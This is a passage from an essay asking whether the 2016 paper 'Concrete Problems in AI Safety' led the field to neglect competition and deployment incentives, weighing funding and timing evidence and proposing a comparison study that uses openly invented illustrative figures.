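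None of the three counts measures this field's size or funding. The closest figure comes from the conference papers, where 120 safety papers credit Open Philanthropy and only 10 credit the next largest philanthropic funder. This shows how few philanthropic sources the technical work has, but not how grants are split between technical and governance work. A division of labour works only if the second group is large enough, and Dafoe's remark that scholarly attention was negligible suggests that it was not in 2018.

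Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and engineers to study the same failures together. Even with a large governance field, if engineers study the model and governance scholars study treaties, perhaps nobody studies the manager who overrules a tester. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* addresses this gap through case studies of the Space Shuttle Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX.

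### Weighing the causal claim

The best argument that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" contributed to this neglect is that it shaped what counted as AI safety. It gave a young field its vocabulary and a list of respectable problems. People who later surveyed the field used that vocabulary to decide what to include, and companies, funders and students could then take the surveys as a guide to what AI safety was. Competition could be left out without anyone arguing that it was unimportant. Amodei and Olah, two of the paper's authors, also gained unusual power over research when they helped found Anthropic, so the framing could also have spread through hiring and budgets.

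Funding is a less convincing explanation of how the idea spread among researchers. Four of the 2016 authors advised Open Philanthropy, whose grants might have promoted the accident framing. But only about 5% of the conference safety papers credit Open Philanthropy, and it offered money for policy work too.

Timing counts against the causal claim. In 2019, three years after the paper, the three conferences accepted nine safety papers in total. The large rise, from 101 to 370, came in 2024, after ChatGPT had made language models a big business. Strauss and colleagues also report that OpenAI's early work focused more on models in use than its later work did. Amodei co-wrote one of their examples, the 2019 announcement of the language model GPT-2. If the 2016 framing had narrowed OpenAI's view, the effect should have been strongest while Amodei and the paper's other authors worked there.

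The nine papers also suggest that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* drew few people away from studying competition or corporate incentives. Without the paper, most of the machine learning researchers it attracted would probably have kept improving AI systems. It could only have diverted researchers who were already worried about AI and had the skills for either kind of work. That group was small in 2016, but it included people who later ran laboratories and research programmes.

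There is fairly strong evidence that machine learning researchers and AI companies neglected competition and deployment incentives, though nobody knows how much attention would have been right. The evidence is much weaker for AI risk research as a whole, because no count of that research properly includes the governance field. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) probably reinforced the neglect a little by helping to settle what the word "safety" covered, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. The preference for technical problems was older, companies had their own reasons to avoid the subject, and university researchers, who did not have those reasons, showed much of the same neglect.

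### A comparison that could settle it

The obvious study would compare the topics of safety research before and after June 2016. On its own this would mislead, because much else changed in the same years. A better design would add a neighbouring field that grew up in the same conferences with a different founding vocabulary, such as research on fairness in machine learning. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of papers on competition and incentives changed like this:

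| Field | Before June 2016 | After June 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6% | 2% | −4 points |
| Machine learning fairness | 5% | 2% | −3 points |

Attention to competition and deployment incentives fell by four points in AI safety and, over the same period, by three points in fairness research, which had its own vocabulary. If the two fields would otherwise have changed in step, the accident framing accounts for only one point of the fall in AI safety, and something common to both fields, such as conference habits, accounts for the other three.

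Such a study would be weakest for the early years. The main conferences had only nine safety papers in 2019, so there were probably too few before 2016 for a percentage to mean much, and researchers would have to include reports, workshop papers and forum posts. They would also need people to read and label a sample, since a language model that sees only abstracts may miss a discussion of incentives. It would be easier to compare papers that cite the 2016 paper with papers that do not, but people who were already interested in accidents were the most likely to cite it.

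Interviews could reach researchers who considered working on competition but chose something else, whom a count would miss. They could say whether the accident framing put them off, or whether they lacked data, training or a job. People tend to remember flattering reasons for their choices, so the interviewers would also want documents from the time, such as rejected grant applications, reading lists for new researchers and companies' internal research plans.
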